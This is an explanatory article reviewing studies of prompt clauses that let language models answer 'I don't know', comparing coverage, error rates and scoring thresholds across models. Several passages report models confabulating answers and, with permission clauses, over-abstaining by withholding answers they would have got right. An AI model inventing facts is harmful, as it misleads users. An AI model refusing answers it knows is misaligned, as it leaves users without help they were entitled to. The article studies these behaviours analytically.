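# Permission to Say "Unknown" or "Unverified": Whether It Reduces Invented Answers from Language Models

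## What are these clauses, and how is their effect measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question, even when they never learned the answer. To prevent this, people often add a sentence to their prompts such as "If you don't know, say so." A permission clause is any wording that allows or instructs the model to say that it does not know something or cannot verify it.

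Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short example of such a clause failing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the paper's first author, and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three separate attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

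Three attempts at one question are weak evidence about clauses in general. But the model gave three different dates, which suggests it invented them, since it would probably have repeated a wrong date it had learned. The words "if you know" imply that the model may decline to answer, but the prompt doesn't specify what to write instead, and the required format only allows a date.

Researchers mostly call an answer like "15 June" a hallucination. The narrower term "confabulation" means a specific, confident answer that the model has invented. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods in general, including miscounting. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, again with "if you know" in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training text, and a clause that asks about uncertainty can do little when the model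 has learned a common mistake as fact. Tests of factual knowledge usually count all of these as wrong answers, so a fall in wrong answers is an indirect sign of a fall in confabulation.

Abstention means declining to answer because of uncertainty or missing evidence. A model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon for safety reasons, even when it could answer correctly. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompts that encourage abstention, excludes such refusals from its measurements.

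### The forms a clause can take

Prompt writers have used at least five forms, and they ask different things of the model. The wordings below are typical examples.

| Form | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Bare permission | "You may answer 'I don't know.'" |
| Instruction to abstain when unsure | "If you are not sure of the answer, say 'I don't know.'" |
| "Unknown" as an option in a list | "Label each statement TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN." |
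| Label on single claims | "Put [Unverified] before any statement you could not check." |
| Stated threshold or payoff | "Answer only if you are more than 90% confident." |

Bare permission to abstain does not require the model to do so. An instruction requires the model to abstain when it is not sure, but does not define "sure". Zong and colleagues criticize "I don't know" prompts in general for leaving the threshold for abstaining unspecified. An "Unknown" option lets the model abstain without breaking the required answer format. A label differs from all of these because it keeps the doubtful claim in the text and adds a warning for the reader. Its benefit depends on the model labeling the right claims.

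A stated confidence threshold supplies the missing definition of "sure". Kalai and colleagues propose wording for the instructions of the standard tests developers use to compare models. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, since a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.9.

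A prompt can also state only the points and leave the model to work out the threshold. One scheme that Zong and colleagues use gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes 1 away for a wrong one and gives 0.4 for abstaining. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering has the higher expected score when *p* − (1 − *p*) is more than 0.4, which means *p* is above 0.7. In both kinds of prompt, the confidence threshold is the probability of being correct above which the model should answer. No one awards the points during the experiment, so whether a model acts on the scheme described in the prompt has to be tested.

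### From GPT-3 prompts to official advice

The practice dates to the first months of public experiments with GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. That July, Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, in which the model answered common-sense questions well (a giraffe has two eyes) but also answered absurd ones (the sun has one eye). Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that it all depended on the text placed before the conversation, which had to specify what the AI in the dialogue could and could not do. He added an opening describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and included two examples of nonsense questions.

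Arram Sabeti tested the idea on about fifty questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He added more worked examples and set the model to always choose the most probable next word. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones it had no way to answer, such as what the password to Larry Page's email account is. Sabeti wondered whether the model could be taught to distinguish questions it can't answer from nonsense.

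His trial also showed that examples can easily mislead the model. GPT-3 at first labeled "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, apparently because both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" examples fixed this error, but the model still rejected reasonable questions about rainbows in Hawaii, a subject that appeared in one of the nonsense "How" examples.

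Andrew Mayne, who was writing about GPT-3 at OpenAI at the time, used worked examples to get the model to say when it did not know an answer. In *Prompts to Reduce Hallucinations* he recalls showing it a list of statements, each with the right response. The response to "Tom Hanks is an actor" was "true", and the response to "Zigabur Karbinski won the Pulitzer Prize", about a person Mayne had made up, was "I don't know". When he followed the list with a question that normally drew an invented answer, such as the year Tom Hanks went to the moon, the model became more likely to say that it did not know. Mayne gives no counts and claims only that the prompt worked better than having none. OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt in the Playground, its web page for trying out models, used "Unknown" for much the same purpose, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *contra hofstadter on gpt 3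 nonsense* pointed out.

Ernest Davis (2022) was less impressed and suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He wrote a prompt that allowed three replies: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that the model could not answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. GPT-3 answered seven questions, five of them correctly. It also said "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When Davis repeated some of the questions with an older prompt that did not mention "I don't know", GPT-3 gave wrong answers to those on which it had abstained. The "I don't know" option had prevented some false statements, but it had also suppressed answers that any adult could give. From a sample of only about 25 questions, Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance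 at distinguishing the three categories but was certainly not reliable.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recommended the technique on an older page of its documentation, *Minimizing hallucinations*, which calls it "giving Claude an out". The sample prompt asks for the capital of Burkina Faso and tells the model to say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" if it lacks the information for a confident answer. The page separately suggests telling Claude to answer only if it is very confident, which sets a confidence threshold without giving a number.

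The current page, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, still lists the technique first and states that it "can drastically reduce false information", but gives no measurement to support this. The page also presents two different forms of clause. The explanation describes giving Claude permission to admit uncertainty, while the sample wording instructs Claude, when reviewing a report on a company takeover, to use a set sentence about insufficient information if it is unsure or the report lacks what it needs. Developers who follow the explanation will therefore run a different prompt from those who copy the sample, and a test of one prompt would not establish how well the other works.

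### What the model is reporting on

Anthropic's takeover prompt combines two conditions that call for different reports. "I am unsure" concerns the model's own knowledge, while "The report lacks the information" concerns a document that anyone can inspect. Likewise, "I don't know" describes the speaker's own knowledge, and "unverified" means that nobody has checked.

A chatbot with no search tool and no documents has checked nothing, so the label "unverified" would be accurate on everything it states from memory, including that Paris is the capital of France. If it labeled all of those claims, the label would not help readers decide which ones to doubt. If it labels only some of them, as in the user-made prompt known as the "Reality Filter", the label indicates the model's confidence instead of whether a claim was checked.

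"Unverified" has a more definite meaning when the prompt defines the check. In another of its current examples, Anthropic has Claude draft a press release from product briefs, then look for a direct quotation from the documents to support each claim. Claude removes any claim that has none and leaves empty square brackets in its place. A reader can repeat this check, but it establishes only that the documents contain the claim, so it would not catch an error in a product brief.

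Whether a question has an answer matters as much as the model's output. Other people know Kalai's birthday even if a model lacks it, but an unanswerable question has no correct answer that anyone can give. Such a question may rest on a false premise (the year in which Tom Hanks went to the moon), lack necessary information ("What have I got in my pocket?", which Sabeti borrowed from *The Hobbit*) or concern a fact that no one can yet know, such as the winner of the 2055 World Series (GPT-3's answer to Sabeti was the New York Yankees).

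To abstain well on answerable questions, a model needs some sense of the limits of its own knowledge, while on unanswerable ones it has to recognize that the question can't be answered, which even a model with vast knowledge can fail to do. Abstaining can withhold a correct answer only if the question is answerable, so a model that always responds "I don't know" gets a perfect score on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions. For this reason, Zong and colleagues use only questions with a verifiable answer.

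### Counting what a clause gains and loses

Suppose a model faces 100 answerable questions and has to answer them all. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A researcher then adds a permission clause, and the model answers 70 of the questions, 54 correctly and 16 incorrectly, and abstains on 30. Had it answered those 30 as well, it would have got 6 right and 24 wrong. All the numbers in this example are invented. Four measures describe the change:

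- Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers: 70 of 100, or 70%.
- The wrong-answer share is the share of the given answers that are wrong: 16 of 70, or about 23%, down from 40%.
- Error capture is the share of would-be errors on which the model abstains: 24 of 40, or 60%.
- Correct-answer retention is the share of would-be correct answers that the model still gives: 54 of 60, or 90%.

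The six correct answers that the model kept back are cases of over-abstention.

Ordinary accuracy, the number of correct answers out of all questions, would show this clause as a plain loss, since it falls from 60% to 54%. It gives an abstention and a false statement the same score of zero. The wrong-answer share has the opposite weakness and ignores whatever the model withholds. Comparing the clause with other ways of handling the same 100 questions makes both problems visible:

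| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Wrong-answer share | Error capture | Correct-answer retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Abstains on 30 questions, mostly would-be errors | 54 | 16 | 30 | 70% | 23% | 60% | 90% |
| Abstains on 30 questions at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 70% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Abstains on 70 questions | 27 | 3 | 70 | 30% | 10% | 93% | 45% |
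| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | no answers to count | 100% | 0% |

The model in the last row makes no false statements but is useless. Kalai and colleagues mention the same degenerate case, a model that avoids every error by answering "I don't know" to everything. If a study reports only how many wrong answers disappeared, readers cannot distinguish such a model from an excellent one.

The row with 70 abstentions is harder to judge because it has the lowest share of wrong answers of any model that answers questions, but has lost more than half of the correct answers. Someone looking up drug doses might accept that tradeoff, but someone preparing for a quiz would not.

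Zong and colleagues combine the last two columns by adding error capture to correct-answer retention and subtracting 1, a measure known as Youden's J. It is 0 for a model that always answers, always abstains or abstains at random, and 1 for a model that abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong. The selective model in the second row scores 0.5 and the very cautious one about 0.38, so by this measure the cautious model is worse at picking out its own errors, although fewer of its answers are wrong. The measure gives the two rates equal weight, so a user for whom one wrong answer does great harm may still prefer the cautious model.

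### The two-stage test

Calculating error capture and correct-answer retention requires knowing what the model would have answered if it had not abstained, which a normal test does not record. Zong and colleagues first give the model the question and the clause, and it either answers or responds "I don't know". After each abstention, they require its best guess. They then grade both the answers and the guesses, which sorts the questions into four groups. In the invented example, these are 54 correct answers given, 16 wrong answers given, 6 correct answers withheld and 24 wrong answers withheld.

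The method uses the forced guess to approximate the answer the model would have given without the clause. The two can differ because a model can answer differently on each run, as the three birthdays show, and because asking for a best guess is a new instruction that can itself change the answer. The method also counts lucky guesses as correct answers withheld, even though the model was right to abstain. A model that knows nothing will guess right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, but much less often on questions with many possible answers, such as names and dates.

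Part of this assumption can be checked. If a clause changes only which answers the model volunteers, the share of wrong answers among all 100, volunteered and forced, should stay roughly the same across prompts. Zong and colleagues compared a plain question with three increasingly elaborate prompts on three models, and this overall share changed only modestly.

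## Does plain permission reduce wrong answers to factual questions?

Measuring the effect of a permission clause requires asking the same model the same questions with and without it. Zong and colleagues did this with PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions built from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Many of the questions are about obscure subjects, so models often lack the answer.

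The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The plain prompt told the model to answer the question and begin with "Answer:". A second prompt added "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" The second prompt set no confidence threshold and offered no points for abstaining.

The paper reports coverage and the wrong-answer share, which together give these counts per 1,000 questions:

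| Model | Clause | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | no | 453 | 517 | 30 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 226 | 64 | 710 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | no | 555 | 444 | 1 | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | yes | 475 | 229 | 296 | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 305 | 658 | 37 | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | yes | 2 | under 1 | 998 | 12.1% |

All three models gave fewer wrong answers with the clause, but they also gave fewer right ones, and the size of that loss differed greatly. Gemini gave 215 fewer wrong answers and 80 fewer right ones. GPT-5 mini gave 453 fewer wrong answers but lost 227 right ones, half of its total. Llama answered only about 30 of the 14,267 questions, so its low share of wrong answers is based on a handful of errors and has a margin of 11 percentage points either way.

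### Why one sentence had three effects

The models' best guesses after abstaining help explain the difference. GPT-5 mini had an error capture of 88% and a correct-answer retention of 47%, while Gemini had 47% and 84%. Youden's J, which combines the two rates, was 0.345 for GPT-5 mini and 0.306 for Gemini. By this measure, the two models were about equally good at telling their errors from their correct answers, but GPT-5 mini abstained much more readily. Without a stated threshold, each model decided how readily to abstain.

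Both models did better than they would have by abstaining at random. If GPT-5 mini had chosen the 290 questions it answered at random, about 150 of its answers would have been wrong instead of 64. Gemini would have given about 304 wrong answers instead of 229. Still, many of the abstentions were unnecessary, because the model's best guess would have been correct in roughly 255 of GPT-5 mini's 710 abstentions and about 93 of Gemini's 296.

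With the short clause, Llama captured 100.0% of its errors but retained only 0.6% of its correct answers, for a J of 0.006. The model could evidently separate doubtful answers from sound ones better than that. When Zong and colleagues used a longer prompt that also asked for a confidence rating and set out points and principles, Llama answered 45% of the questions and its J rose to 0.49.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clause, because the second prompt also told the model to follow any "I don't know" with its best guess in the same response. The model could therefore abstain and still give an answer. People who write "if you don't know, say so" rarely ask for a guess as well, so their models might abstain less often.

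There are smaller doubts too. GPT-5 mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and the appendix gives its access name as "openai/gpt-5.5", which is hard to reconcile with "GPT-5 mini", the name used in the rest of the paper. Zong and colleagues also asked each question only once per prompt. Another of their tables lists GPT-5 mini's wrong-answer share without the clause as 52.3% instead of 53.3%, but that difference is too small to matter here.

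### The same jump without a request to guess

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used a clause that did not ask for a guess: "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'." He tested four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, for 12 versions in all. Half of the 500 questions came from PopQA and half from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. On average, the versions abstained on 4% of the questions without the clause and 55% with it. Abstention can therefore rise sharply without the offer of a second try.

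When Moon told the same versions never to abstain, they answered 47% of these questions correctly on average. They would therefore have got about 53% wrong, which is close to the 55% on which they abstained. This similarity doesn't show that they abstained on the questions they would have got wrong, since a model that abstained at random on half the questions would have a similar abstention rate. Moon warns against treating a high abstention rate as a sign that a model is following the rule in its prompt.

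He also tried a line that restricts the reply: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." It had almost the same average effect on the 12 versions, raising abstention from 4% to 54%. Individual models reacted very differently, as these examples show:

| Model | Abstention without the line | Abstention with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 18% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 30% |
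| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 81% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 90% |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 abstained more than the smaller version, while the larger Qwen3 abstained less than the smaller one. A developer who moves a tested prompt to another model could get anything from a few more abstentions to abstentions on nearly every question.

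The short format alone is an unlikely cause. In a related comparison, where the prompt already stated a 75% confidence threshold, asking for a reply of a few words lowered average abstention from 20% to 9%. Telling the model what words to use when abstaining probably matters more than limiting the length of its reply.

### When most answers would be wrong

Zong and colleagues repeated their comparison on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions that proved much harder for the same models. These are the counts per 1,000 questions:

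| Model | Clause | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | no | 127 | 873 | 0 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 28 | 129 | 843 | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | no | 274 | 726 | 0 | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | yes | 201 | 417 | 382 | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 55 | 941 | 4 | 94.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | yes | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | no answers to count |

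With the permission clause, GPT-5 mini gave 85% fewer wrong answers but also 78% fewer right ones. More than four in five of its remaining answers were still wrong, so someone who received an answer was hardly better off than before. The share of given answers that were wrong fell by about 5 percentage points for both GPT-5 mini and Gemini, and for each model the margins of error with and without the clause overlap.

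Error capture was almost the same as on PopQA, at 85% for GPT-5 mini and 43% for Gemini. Retention fell further, to 24% and 75% respectively. GPT-5 mini's J was only 0.097, so it abstained almost at random on these questions. The clause prevented hundreds of false statements, but mainly because the models answered fewer questions.

Moon reports a more extreme result for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 200 questions from SimpleQA-Verified. With no mention of abstaining in the prompt, the model abstained on 20% of the questions and answered 6% correctly. When instructed to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, it abstained on 88%, and all 24 of its answers were wrong.

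### Leading commercial models

Kalai and colleagues tested four of the strongest models of late 2025 on the original SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions. Their prompt went beyond plain permission and told the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below a stated threshold. Moon reprints the results on the points scale described earlier, where, at a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points and an abstention earns 0. The average scores per question were −1.01 for Claude Opus 4.5, −1.19 for Grok 4, −1.34 for GPT-5 and −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro.

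These scores imply a minimum error rate. Right answers can only raise the score, so a model averaging −1.01 must have answered at least 11% of all questions (1.01/9) incorrectly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the minimum is 17%. Each of these models would have scored better by abstaining on every question. Moon's comparison doesn't include scores for the same four models without the instruction, so it shows that they still gave wrong answers when permitted to abstain, but not how many more they would have given without that permission.

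On easier questions the risk runs the other way. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, gave TriviaQA questions such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" to GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether it knew the answer. The answers to the two questions allow a thought experiment: what would happen if each model abstained exactly when it claimed not to know? Per 1,000 questions, the result would be:

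| Model | Wrong answers prevented | Right answers lost | Wrong answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 34 | 40 | 113 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 28 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 146 | 36 |

No model here received a permission clause, and a model that did might abstain on different questions. Still, the figures illustrate a problem for any clause when the model is usually right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93% of the questions correctly, so there were only 68 errors per 1,000 to prevent, and even a modest tendency to doubt correct answers outweighed them. On PopQA, by contrast, GPT-5 mini avoided two wrong answers for each right one it lost.

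### Prompting compared with training

A prompt can only draw on a model's existing ability to recognize what it doesn't know, but developers can also train a model to abstain. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for this purpose from TriviaQA, using 87,622 questions for training and development and another 11,313 for testing. Zong and colleagues cite this early study as a source for their plain "I don't know" prompt.

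The early training methods were similar. Researchers asked the model the training questions, marked those it seemed unable to answer, and trained it to respond "I don't know" to them. The result therefore depends on the grading. Cheng and colleagues used software to compare the model's words with the reference answers, citing earlier work in which such matching agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time on another question set. Whenever the software rejects a correct answer, the model is trained to abstain on something it knows.

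More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns to favor those that earn a reward. One of them, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, asked why models trained this way make fewer errors. They compared TruthRL with the same starting model plus a separate filter that withholds answers whose estimated reliability is too low.

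To make the comparison fair, they set the filter so that both systems answered the same share of questions, then split the wrong-answer share *r* into parts:

*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_d

Here *c* is coverage and *r*₀ is the share of questions that the starting model gets wrong when it answers everything. *G*ₐ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. *G*_d is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer. The hypothetical model from the previous section would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. It abstains on 30, of which it would have gotten 24 wrong, so *c* is 0.7 and *G*_d is 0.8. The answers it still gives don't change, so *G*ₐ is 0, and *r* is 0.4/0.7 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.8, or about 23%, as before.

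Across three models and three sets of questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced a wrong answer. The best filter, which asks for several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree in meaning, reached 84.6%. TruthRL was therefore no better than the filter at choosing when to abstain. Its remaining advantage came from better answering, measured by *G*ₐ, which averaged about 5%.

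This comparison is with a filter, which takes more work than adding a sentence to a prompt. For the plain-permission prompt on PopQA, the corresponding share of useful abstentions was about 64% for GPT-5 mini and 69% for Gemini. Those figures come from different models and questions, so they don't show whether a filter or training would have done better on PopQA.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also got more from checking answers than from retraining the model that gives them. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B brought no consistent gain. They then trained a separate copy of the model to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. On TriviaQA, filtering answers by this copy's judgment instead of the original model's raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the wrong-answer share from 23.0% to 14.5%. The improvement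 did not carry over well to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, where the system still scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

But training can improve how accurately a model judges whether it can answer a question. Park and colleagues rewarded small open models for answering correctly and for judging correctly, in a separate conversation, whether they could answer. They scored how well these judgments matched the models' actual correctness, with 0 meaning no relationship and about 2.5 an almost perfect match. Five models scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 afterward, similar to the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.95.

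Moon compared training directly with prompting, though his prompts went beyond plain permission by stating a confidence threshold. He trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was high enough. At a threshold of 75%, which the training had not included, the trained model did no better than the untrained model with the best of three prompts. The same training looked more useful on Qwen2.5-7B. In a single run on 500 questions, it raised the score from just below what the model would get by always abstaining to just above it.

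A short instruction about length also greatly changed how often the trained OLMo model answered. It answered 1% of the questions at that threshold, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

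## Does it help to state how sure the model must be?

When GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were allowed to say "unknown" but not told how sure they had to be, they showed very different levels of caution. Stating a confidence threshold could remove that difference, but only if each model can estimate its chance of being right and acts on that estimate. Standard training and testing encourage models to answer even when their estimated chance of being right is low.

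### Why models guess

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining leads to invented answers even when the text contains no errors.

Their proof compares writing an answer with judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements come from the training text and are valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task by labeling a statement valid whenever it assigns it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The two tasks are then related as follows:

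error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it labels valid and their total probability in the training text. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would improve its predictions.

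If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so its error rate when judging dates is about one half. Doubling that gives nearly 1, so almost every date the model writes for such a person will be wrong.

To estimate how common such gaps are, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of items in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

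error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of facts that appear once and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million examples and δ at zero, the bound is about 18%.

The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many answers the model never saw. In the proof, which is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the errors occur on questions with those unseen answers. The supplement also describes a model that memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses at random on the rest. Its error rate is close to the lower bound, so the bound can't be raised by much.

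Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the model learns to say it about as often as it appears in the text and still guesses the rest of the time. But the theorem doesn't make invented answers inevitable in a finished chatbot, since later training can teach the model to abstain more often.

Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. They reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing invented facts may earn 5 or 6.

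Two OpenAI models show how this can favor the less reliable one. Kalai and colleagues gave both the SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction always to make a best guess:

| Model | Told to guess | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | no | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | no | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
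| o4-mini | yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With the instruction, GPT-5 mini had the higher accuracy. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers GPT-5 mini gave were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

The claim that such tests cause models to guess has less direct support. Developers compare models by their scores on these tests, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether their guessing changed.

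### From a penalty to a threshold

The earlier calculation for a 9-point penalty, which gave a threshold of 90%, works for any penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses *L* points, the threshold is

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

Penalties of 1 and 3 points therefore give thresholds of 50% and 75%, and a penalty of 0 makes every guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 points for the 75% threshold, but this appears to be a mistake, since their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at about 67%.

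A prompt can also reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.75, the threshold is again 75%. More generally, with *a* points for a right answer, *b* points lost for an error and *c* points for abstaining, the threshold is (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*).

Kalai and colleagues call a test question "open rubric" if it states how errors and abstentions count. When the scoring is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty for errors. If the question states the scoring, a single model can do well under any penalty by guessing when errors carry none and abstaining when the penalty is high. They note in the preprint that some exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, announced their penalties.

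Stating the threshold also lets evaluators check whether a model meets it. If every answer has more than a 90% chance of being right, fewer than 10% of the answers should be wrong over a long test. A model's average score falls below zero exactly when the share of its answers that are wrong exceeds 1 − *t*, so a negative score means the answers were less reliable than the prompt required.

### Four leading models on SimpleQA

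Moon reprints SimpleQA scores for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but these cover only part of the experiment. Kalai and colleagues asked the questions as written, then repeated them with the scoring stated for confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. At the three higher thresholds, the stated scoring rewarded abstaining, though a small trial with error penalties gave similar results. All four models ran at default settings, so the experiment is better suited to comparing prompts than to ranking models.

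They also tested a simple way to catch invented answers. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and if not, it abstained. These are the average scores when an error costs 1 point:

| Model | Question only | Scoring stated | Agreement check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
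| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Telling the models how answers would be scored raised every model's score, though only slightly for Gemini. The agreement check alone did about as well for Grok and Claude and clearly better for the other two, but it takes three calls to the model instead of one.

Without stated scoring, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, and Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the check, even though it cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to about 9%. With stated scoring, the check improved the score at every threshold, including zero. At zero, abstaining was pointless, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

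As the stated confidence threshold rose, the models abstained more in all cases but one. But without the agreement check, all four scored below zero at 75% and 90%. More than a quarter of their answers were wrong at the 75% threshold, and more than a tenth at 90%.

These negative scores don't mean that the instruction was useless. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors it prevented. Without stated scoring, the score at a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. At the 90% threshold, the scores that Moon reprints equal the share of right answers minus nine times the share of wrong ones. The right answers must lie somewhere between none and the number each model got when told always to guess, which limits the possible number of wrong ones:

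| Model | Wrong answers, question only | Wrong answers, 90% threshold stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% of questions | 17–25% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 15–20% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 13–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 11–16% |

By this estimate, GPT-5 and Grok gave fewer than half as many wrong answers when the prompt stated a 90% threshold. Claude's wrong answers fell by almost half or more, while Gemini's may have fallen only a little. The scores don't measure how many right answers the models also withheld.

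The size of the penalty also changed which model scored highest. Of the four models, Gemini scored highest and Claude lowest at a penalty of 1, and their positions were reversed at a penalty of 9. Gemini could answer more questions correctly, but when the prompt didn't mention scoring, it abstained on only about 1% of the questions, compared with about a third for Claude.

### What the parts of a longer prompt add

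I-CALM, the longer prompt with which Zong and colleagues got Llama to answer again, combines three elements: the points described earlier (+1, −1 and +0.4 for abstaining), a request to rate confidence from 0 to 1, and five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." They then removed one element at a time. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA:

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong-answer share | Youden's J |
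|---|---|---|---|
| All three elements | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| No points | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| No confidence rating | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| No principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Removing the points or the principles made the model answer more questions and get more of its answers wrong. Removing the confidence rating had the opposite effect, and the model withheld three quarters of its answers. Its J was then 0.30, slightly below the 0.345 it achieved with a plain "I don't know" clause. For this model, points and principles improved on plain permission only when the prompt also asked for a confidence rating.

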